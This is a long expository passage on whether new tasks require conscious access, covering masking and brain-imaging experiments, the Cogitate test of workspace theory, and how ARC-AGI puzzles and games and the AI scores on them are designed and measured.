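Kunde, Kiesel and Hoffmann (2003), in *Conscious control over the content of unconscious cognition*, proposed a simpler explanation. When people hear the instructions, they prepare a set of stimuli that should trigger each response. Someone who prepares for 1 and 4 may also include 2 and 3. A hidden 3 then only needs to match this prepared set, without any unconscious comparison with five.

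They tested this in four experiments. In the first, 12 people did the same task as Naccache and Dehaene's participants, and the unpractised digits again had an effect. In the second, another 12 people saw only 3, 4, 6 and 7 as targets, so 1, 2, 8 and 9 lay outside the range they had prepared for. Hidden digits from the practised set produced a 20-millisecond difference. The others produced a difference of only 4 milliseconds, which was not reliable, even though 1 and 9 are the easiest digits to classify as below or above five.

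The third experiment kept the original targets but changed the instructions. The experimenters told 12 people to press one key for 1 or 4 and the other for 6 or 9, without mentioning size. The effect of the unpractised digits reversed, and people responded 9 milliseconds more slowly when the prime was on the same side of five as the target. Some of them said afterwards that they had sorted the digits by shape, with straight lines on the left and curves on the right. A hidden 2 or 3 therefore prepared the response for curved digits, although both numbers are small.

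In the fourth experiment, 12 people saw the targets only as digits and 12 saw them only as words. Hidden numbers had a reliable effect only when they were in the same format as the targets. If people had unconsciously extracted the meaning of each hidden number, "three" and "3" should both have had an effect.

Kunde and colleagues' results weaken the case that people analyse unseen digits afresh when they appear, though they don't show that unconscious processing is rigid. The people who sorted by shape had invented their rule only minutes earlier, and it already governed their responses to hidden digits they had never practised. This supports Dehaene and Naccache's view that a conscious instruction can set up a process that then runs unconsciously. In a review of masked priming, Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) similarly conclude that unseen stimuli can influence how people carry out a task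 they have already set up, but that setting up a new task depends on conscious vision.

### When the hidden stimulus is an instruction

In *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex*, Lau and Passingham (2007) found that a hidden instruction can partly set up a task, which shouldn't be possible if setting up a task requires consciousness. On each trial, a square or a diamond told people whether to judge the sound or the meaning of the next word. A smaller, hidden square or diamond came just before this cue and sometimes indicated the other task. When it did, people performed worse, and their brain activity shifted partway towards the wrong task.

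The effect was stronger when people could barely see the smaller shape than when they saw it better, so it is hard to attribute the effect to a few trials on which people noticed the shape. In *What You Set Is Not What You See*, Leonard and Chiu note that the sample was small, with 12 people, two of whom the researchers excluded. They also explain that the researchers varied visibility by changing the timing. The less visible shape appeared 83 milliseconds before the instruction and the more visible one only 16, so the less visible shape had more time to take effect.

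A later experiment suggests that the effect depends a good deal on the interval between the prime and the instruction. *Unconscious task set priming with phonological and semantic tasks* (Weibel, Giersch and colleagues, 2013) used similar tasks but hid the prime on every trial. It found an effect when the prime came 84 milliseconds before the instruction, but none at 36 milliseconds. Lau and Passingham's stronger effect at low visibility may therefore reflect the longer interval in that condition.

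In *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network*, Simon van Gaal and colleagues (2010) asked people to press a button quickly but hold back if they saw a "no-go" shape. When a mask hid the shape, people usually pressed anyway, but more slowly, as if they had begun to stop and narrowly failed. The delay can be very small. *The Divergent Effects of Fear and Disgust on Inhibitory Control* reports average response times of 475 milliseconds after a hidden no-go signal and 466 after a hidden go signal.

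Dehaene doubted that such experiments showed real control, because van Gaal's earlier effects had appeared only after long practice. *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* (2011) answers part of that doubt. In its experiment, the meaning of the hidden shapes could change from trial to trial, so people had to keep updating which shape meant "stop". The hidden shapes still slowed them down and helped them hold back when a visible no-go target followed. So long practice with a fixed signal isn't necessary. But people still had to learn each shape's current meaning before it could influence them, and nothing suggests that they learned it unconsciously.

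Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel (2012), in *Consciousness and cognitive control*, suggest a reason for the mixed results. Explicit cues, such as a shape that means "stop", seem to work without awareness. Implicit cues are events, such as making a mistake, that call for more control without the person having been instructed to exert it. These seem to require awareness. New problems mostly provide implicit cues. For example, a driver who has taken a wrong turn usually has to realise for herself that she should rethink her route.

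Experiments on unnoticed mistakes support this distinction. In one that Dehaene describes, people had to look away from a target, but sometimes their eyes moved towards it first. Their brains produced an error signal even when they denied making a mistake, but they slowed down on the next trial only when they knew they had made one. In Dehaene's 1998 simulation, every error raised vigilance, whereas an error signal alone doesn't seem to make people more careful. However, larger slips may be both easier to notice and more likely to slow people down, in which case awareness might not be the cause.

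### Combining things that people never saw

The most serious challenge to the global workspace claim comes from experiments that hide both pieces of a new combination from people's awareness. Baars's 1997 argument relied on nobody having shown that people could make such a combination unconsciously.

Reber and colleagues (2012) reported something very close to people doing a new task without awareness. They masked pairs of words so that people wouldn't know what they had seen. Some pairs shared a word, so that A appeared with B, and then B with C. About a minute later, people saw word pairs openly and judged whether the words in each pair belonged together. The hidden pairs altered their judgments of words that were linked only indirectly, like A and C. Since A and C had never appeared together, people must have combined two hidden pairs.

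The researchers suggest that this may depend on the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps form memories. A defender of the strong claim could say that the combination didn't need the workspace because the hippocampus provides a ready-made connection. But a structure that can link any two words is far more general than a dedicated circuit for frightened faces. If it counts as an existing connection, then almost any new association relies on one, and the claim rules out much less.

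Scott and colleagues reported that people formed new associations across the senses without awareness. In one of five experiments, people heard names and saw professions, both below the threshold of awareness. Later, they classified visible professions, each preceded by either the name it had been paired with or a different one. They were slower after the matching name. The first three experiments all found this slowing, and the fifth extended the cross-modal result to stimuli other than words. A consistent difference in either direction means that the brain had linked a particular sound to a particular sight, although it is strange that learning should slow people down, and people used a different strategy when they could see the pairs.

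Sklar and colleagues (2012) used continuous flash suppression to hide multi-word phrases and arithmetic problems, and concluded that people can read the phrases and solve the problems unconsciously. In the arithmetic experiments, people named a visible number faster when it was the answer to a hidden problem. Some of the problems had two steps, such as 9 − 3 − 4. If people can solve those unconsciously, Sackur and Dehaene were wrong that chaining steps requires consciousness.

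This evidence has not held up well. Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data in 2018 and found generally weak support for the effect. That same year, Rabagliati and colleagues failed to reproduce the findings on phrases. Unconscious arithmetic is therefore a poor basis for rejecting the strong claim. The experiments on new associations are better evidence against it, although people learned something much simpler in them.

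In a 2014 review, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch concluded that people can integrate some information unconsciously, but only over shorter distances and times, for simpler associations, or for associations they first learned consciously. This supports the claim that consciousness helps with new combinations more than it supports the claim that consciousness is always necessary. The weak-signal objection still applies, since a weak signal would limit integration in much the same way.

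### How new the tasks were

These experiments cover only the less demanding kinds of novelty. The hidden digits that people hadn't practised were only mildly unfamiliar, because every adult knows the digits 2 and 3. Adding two and then comparing the result with five combines known operations in a new way, as does linking hidden words, in a looser sense. Hidden task cues and stop signals involve hardly any novelty, because people already know what each shape means.

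The reversed Stroop effect is the closest example of inferring a rule, because people may have had to notice that the word usually named the wrong colour. But the task had only two colours and one simple regularity to discover. In none of the masking experiments here did people have to work out a rule like those in the ARC puzzles, find an unknown goal or come up with an idea that nobody has had.

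Implicit learning tasks resemble the ARC puzzles more closely. People study strings of letters that follow complicated rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. In a 2007 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, which Dehaene describes, people judged 81% of the strings correctly. They also bet money on each judgment, and only 49% of their bets were advantageous, so they seemed not to know when they were right. In a card game from the same study, people began choosing the better decks well before they began betting sensibly.

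These people appear to have picked up a rule, or something that worked like one, without knowing that they had. The betting evidence is open to dispute, because cautious people may bet little even when they have some idea of the answer. In another lecture, *Peut-on apprendre sans conscience?* (2009), Dehaene makes the more basic point that the letters were fully visible and had people's full attention. On the workspace account, the brain was broadcasting every example, even if the rule stayed unconscious. Implicit learning therefore counts against the idea that people must be aware of a rule to use it, but not against the idea that they must be aware of the examples.

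In a well-known 2006 study of longer problems, Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that when each car had 12 features, people were better at choosing the best of four cars after spending four minutes on anagrams than after four minutes thinking about the cars. Dehaene objects that people had consciously read all the features beforehand and could have kept thinking about them during the anagrams. Later work also suggested that long deliberation had made people choose worse than they would have immediately, and not that the break had helped.

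An ARC puzzle would be hard to run as a masking experiment. The effects of a hidden prime usually fade within a few hundred milliseconds, but people need far longer to solve a puzzle and have to keep comparing the examples. The effects of Reber's hidden word pairs lasted longer, but they only shifted people's judgments about words and didn't have to support a multi-step solution. Researchers could instead show the puzzle openly and occupy people's attention with a second task, as Merikle and Joordens did. People would probably solve fewer puzzles, but counting digits uses memory as well as attention, so the result wouldn't show which of these they had lacked.

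## Brain recordings during new and practised tasks

Brain scanning allows much longer and more complicated tasks than masking does. If novelty recruits the workspace, the regions that form it should be more active while a task is new than once it is routine. Mashour and colleagues list the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, and the inferior parietal cortex farther back. They add that the anterior temporal cortex, the precuneus and the front and back of the cingulate cortex may be equally important. These regions cover much of the brain, so almost any hard task will probably activate some of them.

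### A list of nouns, practised and then replaced

In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning* (1994), Marcus Raichle and his colleagues measured how practice affects brain activity. People saw nouns and said a suitable verb for each one. For "car", they might say "drive". The researchers tracked blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET) and compared these scans with scans of people repeating the nouns. While the task was new, the most active areas included the anterior cingulate, left prefrontal and left posterior temporal cortex.

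After less than 15 minutes of practice, people used a different brain circuit. A later review, *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance*, describes activity shifting from the left frontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the right side of the cerebellum to the cortex in and around the deep fold at the side of the brain. Introducing a new list of nouns reversed the effects of practice.

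The reversal makes it unlikely that activity had fallen only because people were tired or had got used to the scanner. It also suggests that they had learned particular answers more than the general skill of finding verbs, since the instruction hadn't changed. That fits Dehaene and Naccache's idea that ready-made connections make the workspace unnecessary. But the novelty was mild, because people knew what to do and presumably knew the words.

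Dehaene's 1998 simulation produced much the same rise and fall. However, the imaging came first, and in the 2026 lecture *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, Dehaene counts Raichle's work with the psychologist Michael Posner among the precursors of his theory. The match is therefore weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

Practice also lowers activity in regions that aren't on the workspace list. In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, 33 people practised finger sequences at home for six weeks. The trained sequences came to produce less activity than untrained ones in the parietal cortex and the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. A fall in activity may just mean that a practised task requires less processing in whichever regions it relies on.

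### Regions that respond to difficulty

The neuroscientist John Duncan calls a set of frontal and parietal regions the multiple-demand network because they become active in many demanding tasks. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, these tasks include holding things in memory, stopping a response and switching attention. The network overlaps with the proposed workspace in the lateral frontal and parietal cortex, but the paper's list of regions doesn't include the precuneus or the posterior cingulate.

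Researchers usually locate the network by comparing a hard version of a task with an easy one. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, used scans of 63 people who had to remember either four or eight positions in a grid. The eight-position version is harder but no more novel, so new tasks may activate the network simply because they are difficult.

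Michael Cole and his colleagues came closer to isolating novelty. They combined a small set of rules into 64 tasks, had people practise a few of the tasks, and then gave them instructions for the others. In one task, people had to judge whether the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for two words, and respond with the left index finger. The unpractised tasks were new combinations of known operations, and people can often perform such tasks correctly the first time.

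In a 2010 experiment, Cole's group found that people used the prefrontal cortex to prepare for both new and practised tasks, but the order of activity differed. For a new task, activity in the dorsolateral region, which the researchers linked to individual rules, came before activity in the frontmost region, which they linked to combining the rules. For a practised task, the order was reversed. The 1998 simulation doesn't predict this reversal, because its workspace has no separate levels for individual rules and their combination.

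*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation* also describes one way people fail at new tasks. The more rules a task involves, the more errors people with low fluid intelligence make, and even a rule they know doesn't currently apply can cause errors. They have been told every rule, so their difficulty seems to be focusing on the relevant one. That is closer to the job of Norman and Shallice's supervisory system than to making information available.

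### Damage and fluid intelligence

Recordings show which brain regions are active during a task, and studies of people with brain damage can show which regions the task requires. Several teams have used such studies to investigate fluid intelligence. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the ability to solve hard new problems when earlier learning is of limited use. The usual tests are much like ARC puzzles. In Raven's matrices, people see a pattern of geometric figures with one missing and choose the figure that completes it.

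*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others, reports on 80 people with damage to limited parts of the cortex. The researchers had selected certain frontal and parietal regions in advance. Damage to each of these regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not.

Language regions lie right beside the multiple-demand network, so Woolgar and colleagues later checked whether damage to the language regions could explain the loss. They estimated each patient's scores before the damage from age and a reading test, then compared them with current scores. Patients with more damage to the network had larger losses (r = −0.30), whereas damage to the language regions was not detectably related to the loss (r = 0.04). A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in loss between patients.

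Cipolotti, Tim Shallice and colleagues, however, found in a study of 227 patients and 165 healthy people that only patients with frontal damage did worse on Raven's matrices, especially those with damage on the right. Scores did not depend on whether the damage reached the multiple-demand network or how much of it lay there.

The two teams measured damage differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Woolgar and colleagues estimated the volume of damage within the network. Cipolotti and colleagues calculated the percentage of each patient's damage that fell within it, so a small injury entirely inside the network counted as more extensive than a large one that destroyed more of the network but also spread beyond it. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, so the comparison between patients with and without network damage is also rather weak.

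Both teams found that frontal damage can make people worse at new problems. The patients were awake and able to take the tests, and both teams had excluded people with certain serious visual or language problems. The patients could presumably see the figures even when they couldn't find the pattern. Conscious access to a problem is not enough to solve it, but these results don't show whether it is necessary.

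### Why a busy workspace region is hard to interpret

The imaging experiments vary how new the task is, while the participants remain conscious throughout. Raichle's participants could still see the nouns after practice, even though activity in their frontal cortex had fallen.

Workspace theorists can explain this. Dehaene says in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, another 2026 lecture, that ignition should occur whenever people consciously perceive something but should last longer if they have to work with it. PET adds up blood flow over tens of seconds, so a shorter burst of activity looks the same as a weaker one.

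But a new task also takes more effort, uses more working memory, requires more control over habits and causes more mistakes. Any of these could raise activity in the same regions. None of these imaging studies varied novelty and awareness independently while keeping difficulty constant, which researchers would have to do to separate these factors from conscious access.

Experiments that vary awareness have a similar problem if people must say whether they saw something, because reporting also takes memory and a decision. Dehaene describes an experiment in which Michael Pitts and his colleagues tried to address this by showing people the same shapes in three phases. In the first phase, people were busy with another task and many didn't notice the shapes. The researchers then asked about the shapes, so people noticed them in the second phase while still doing the other task. In the third phase,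 the task was to judge the shapes.

A late brain wave called the P3b appeared only when the shapes mattered to the task. An earlier wave, starting about 200 milliseconds after a shape appeared, was present whenever people noticed the shapes. Dehaene had long treated the P3b as a leading sign of conscious access, but he now says it often reflects what people do with information once they are conscious of it.

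Dellert and colleagues (2021) repeated this design with faces while scanning people's brains. Noticing a face was associated with weak prefrontal activity. When the faces became relevant to the task, activity grew stronger and spread through a large frontal and parietal network. If noticing something produces so little activity, most of the activity scanners detect during a new task probably reflects doing the task.

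### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of workspace theory comes from the Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers who worked with supporters of workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the consortium's first experiment. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain and don't think consciousness requires broadcast.

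Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as failure, before researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The team studied 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

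Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, people looked out for two particular targets. When these were a face and an object, for example, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant. This let the team look for brain activity that didn't depend on the task. The experiment didn't vary awareness, since every picture was visible.

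| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what people see | The prefrontal cortex carries the content. | The back of the brain carries it best, and prefrontal signals add nothing. | Both areas distinguished faces from objects. The prefrontal cortex carried no detectable information about identity and little or none about orientation. Its signals added nothing. |
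| What happens while a picture stays visible | A prefrontal burst occurs when the picture appears and another when it disappears. | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. | The prefrontal burst occurred only at the start. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation faded. |
| How areas communicate | Visual areas briefly synchronise with the prefrontal cortex. | Areas at the back stay synchronised. | The planned measure supported neither theory. Another measure found brief links with the prefrontal cortex but no lasting ones at the back. |

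The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing burst of activity when a picture disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the equipment could detect it. Ferrante and colleagues argue that the workspace should have registered the change from a picture to a blank screen, because it is an obvious change in experience.

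Integrated information theory did no better on its central prediction, which was lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Boly, Koch and Tononi, who support that theory, point out that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They still conclude that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness and that broadcast is unnecessary. The data can't establish that, because nobody tested whether experience survives when the prefrontal cortex is switched off.

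Dehaene emphasises that the initial prefrontal burst occurred even for irrelevant pictures and lasted about 200 milliseconds however long the picture was shown. He isn't surprised that identity and orientation were hard to detect, because he thinks the neurons coding for them are intermingled, so an electrode that pools tens of thousands of neurons would blur their signals together. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys do show detailed prefrontal codes.

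He suggests that the second burst was missing because people were already thinking about something else and didn't notice the picture disappear. The protocol published in 2023 had predicted a second burst only "if this offset is consciously detected", so he didn't add that condition after the fact. However, the experiment didn't measure whether people noticed the picture disappear.

Lepauvre and colleagues (2026), including Dehaene, then tested his suggestion indirectly by adding a second task, a decision about a sound. A picture's appearance slowed this decision considerably, even when the picture wasn't a target and needed no response, but its disappearance had very little effect. So the pictures seem to have occupied some limited-capacity system briefly when they first appeared, as Dehaene had suggested. Someone who thinks that experience outlasts access could accept this result and still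 say that people went on seeing the picture.

The Cogitate results matter less for the claim about novelty than their prominence suggests, because participants didn't have to work out a rule or solve a problem. Ferrante and colleagues also point out that they tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, and that theorists could change those locations while keeping the theory's computational core. For global workspace theory, that core includes the idea that broadcast helps with new tasks, in a brain or a machine.

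### From recruitment to necessity

Brain recordings support the claim that new tasks recruit several of the proposed workspace regions, though this may be because the tasks are difficult rather than because they are new. The recordings can't show that new tasks require conscious access or broadcast. In his reply to the Cogitate results, Dehaene himself calls the methods "purely correlational" and says this limitation applies to any brain-imaging experiment.

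Brain damage also provides more direct evidence about conscious access. Dehaene describes a 2009 experiment in which his group showed masked digits to 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. The patients had a higher threshold for seeing the digits than healthy people did. On trials where patients and healthy people gave the same report about seeing the digit, both groups named it equally accurately, which suggests that the patients' unconscious processing was intact. The patients still had some conscious access, since they saw the digits when the masking was weak enough.

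Prefrontal damage can therefore impair both conscious access and the ability to solve new problems, but that doesn't show that the first impairment causes the second. The prefrontal cortex has many functions, and an injury can disrupt several at once. It would help to test whether the patients with the highest masking thresholds also do worst on new puzzles, even when every figure is clearly visible.

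Researchers can intervene more precisely in animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. To test the claim about novelty, researchers would also need to temporarily silence a proposed workspace region while the animals tried to learn a new rule. If the animals could still detect the cues and perform old tasks but failed to learn the rule, the region would be necessary for something about novelty other than access to the cues.

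## How AI models have scored on tests of novelty

Most of the experiments on people used only slightly new tasks. The ARC-AGI tests involve more novelty, because the test-taker has to infer the rule or even the goal. People and AI models also attempt the same kinds of problem, so the scores are the main evidence that AI models used to handle novelty badly and that the best ones now do much better.

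### How the designers keep the problems new

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A program can become superhuman at Go through enormous amounts of practice and still be unable to learn anything else. This definition counts both prior knowledge and practice against a learner, so the ARC-AGI tests try to minimize them.

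The designers assume only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for ideas people have from very early in life. For example, an object stays the same object when it moves, a closed shape has an inside and an outside, and some things pursue goals. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters or digits, no pictures of real things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go".

The designers make practice less useful by giving every grid puzzle its own rule and only a handful of examples, and by keeping some puzzles secret. They test commercial models on a semi-private set, which could leak because those models run on their developers' computers. They keep a fully private set for contest entries, which must run without internet access under ARC Prize's rules.

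Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on very similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) came to believe that this was happening, whether or not developers intended it. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used ARC's number codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to leave very little that is new in the secret ones.

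For the third test, the designers therefore published only 25 of the 135 games, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The designers also made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that practice on the public games would help less. Except on some easy opening levels, a player who presses keys at random should complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

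### A small grid puzzle

The example puzzle below is much smaller than most real ones, which can have up to 30 by 30 cells. Dots stand for black cells, and letters stand for red, green, purple, orange, blue and yellow ones.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
before     after      before     after      before     after
. . . G    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    B . . Y    ? ? ? ?
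. R R .    . G G .    P P P .    O O O .    B . . .    ? ? ? ?
. R R .    . G G .    . . . .    . . . .    B B . .    ? ? ? ?
. . . .    . . . .    . . . O    . . . .    . . . .    ? ? ? ?
```

In the first example, a green cell disappears and a red square turns green. Several rules would explain this, such as red always turning green, or a shape taking the colour of whatever is above it. Neither of these explains the second example, which has no red or green and has its single orange cell below the purple bar. A rule that fits both examples is that the larger shape takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell turns black.

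In the test grid, the single cell is the yellow one at the top right, so it turns black. The four blue cells turn yellow, and the other eleven cells stay black:

```
Y . . .
Y . . .
Y Y . .
. . . .
```

An answer counts only if every cell is correct. With ten possible colours for each of 16 cells, there are 10^16 possible answers, so a random guess will almost certainly be wrong.

The solver has to find the single cell, read its colour and use it elsewhere. On the workspace account, broadcast makes the colour available to whatever process recolours the shape. But a program could solve the puzzle by passing results along a fixed chain of operations. A program with 50 built-in operations, such as finding the smallest shape or recolouring the largest, could try all 125,000 chains of three and keep the ones that reproduce both examples. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, used a search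 of this general kind and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

Both examples also fit a different rule, in which the shape takes the colour of whatever is in the last column. That rule gives the same answer here, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver found.

### A game without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The player chooses one action at a time, and nothing changes between turns. A person sees the board as a picture, but a model receives it as 4,096 numbers, one for the colour of each cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The model also gets no list of objects and no reward for partial progress, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

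One of the public games, which has the deliberately meaningless code name tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The player starts without knowing this and has to find out by trial which cells are obstacles, how the guards behave and where to go. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine things learned earlier.

ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play tu93 in a special set-up that let it write and run code. Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the board. People had no such tools, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the 13 who tried this game finished all nine levels.

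### How ARC Prize scores a game

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a actions, the model's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and ARC Prize stops it if it reaches five times the human number. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the maximum as well, which would allow about 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the highest score for a level.

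Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels,

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A level the model doesn't finish scores zero. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, so very quick play on early levels can't make up for failing later ones. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

Suppose people need ten actions for each level of a five-level game. A model finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 15 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.44, and its game score is

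(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.44) / 15 = 0.19

So a model can work out a good deal about a game and still score only 19%. But that can't explain a score below 1%. Finishing just the first level at a human pace earns almost 5% in a six-level game and almost 2% in a ten-level game. The models that averaged less than 1% at launch must rarely have finished even the tutorial level at close to that pace.

### What 100% means for people

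The human action count comes from tests of 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid each of them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Each person tried about nine games, with one attempt at each. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two people finished every level.

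This is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, all ten people who tried the game called r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Overall, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

For each level, h is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so people who got stuck aren't counted. To score 100%, a model has to finish every level about as efficiently as a typical successful player, which most human attempts did not do. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* puts the average tester's score at about 48%. An AI model that scores 60% may therefore be doing better than an average person, especially on the hidden games, which people also find harder.

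The reported launch scores differ partly because this baseline changed. Originally, h was the second-best human result. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median because a lucky early choice could give one player a count that was very hard to match. This made the target easier and raised scores slightly. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.26% as the score for frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.37%. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* puts Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%.

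The new baseline can't be the whole explanation, because an easier target could only have raised GPT-5.4's score, which fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Still, the best launch score was below 1% under either method.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

Chollet and colleagues report that the two people who attempted the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. AI systems took years to come close to those scores. ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the first test in March 2025, has puzzles that need several rules or steps and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

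| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | A contest entry that used test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | – | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from Poetiq | – | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
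| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, the contest winner | – | 91.25% |

Test-time training means updating a model's weights using the examples in the problem it is solving. Poetiq's software repeatedly checked and revised Gemini's solutions. The figures for Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

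*Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score comes from the hidden part of the test. His program had to run offline, so it couldn't use a commercial model such as Claude or GPT. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark for the main award, which no team had passed in the previous two years. The contest uses fully private puzzles, while commercial models are tested on semi-private ones, so small differences between contest scores and commercial models' scores don't mean much.

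These results show that AI systems can infer a rule from a few examples. They are weaker evidence that the puzzles were new to the systems. If a developer has trained a model on millions of similar puzzles, a hidden puzzle with its own rule may need only a slight variation on something the model has practised. ARC Prize thought such practice was helping models in 2025 but couldn't tell how much.

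### Scores on the games

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend so much on the harness that a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. The table gives both scores where available.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (in the original official set-up) | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
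| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's account of the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. Fable scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, so the 97.7% presumably comes from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also lists 99.1% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, again without naming the harness.

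Astra's score of 99.9% often appeared next to the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for eight weeks.

The gap between Sol and Opus 5 in July is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute about whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, some of Opus 5's lead may have come from the difference in interfaces.

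Contest scores rose too. In a 2025 trial contest with only three hidden games, Tufa Labs won with 12.58%. In 2026 it won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that ran offline. The games and scoring changed in between, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The team's 2025 program was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it used these predictions to explore as many possibilities as it could. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. The 2025 result shows that a program can score above zero on an unfamiliar game without much understanding of it.

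### Fewer moves than people

Astra, using the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. This run scored 98.6% overall and was separate from the one that scored 99.9%.

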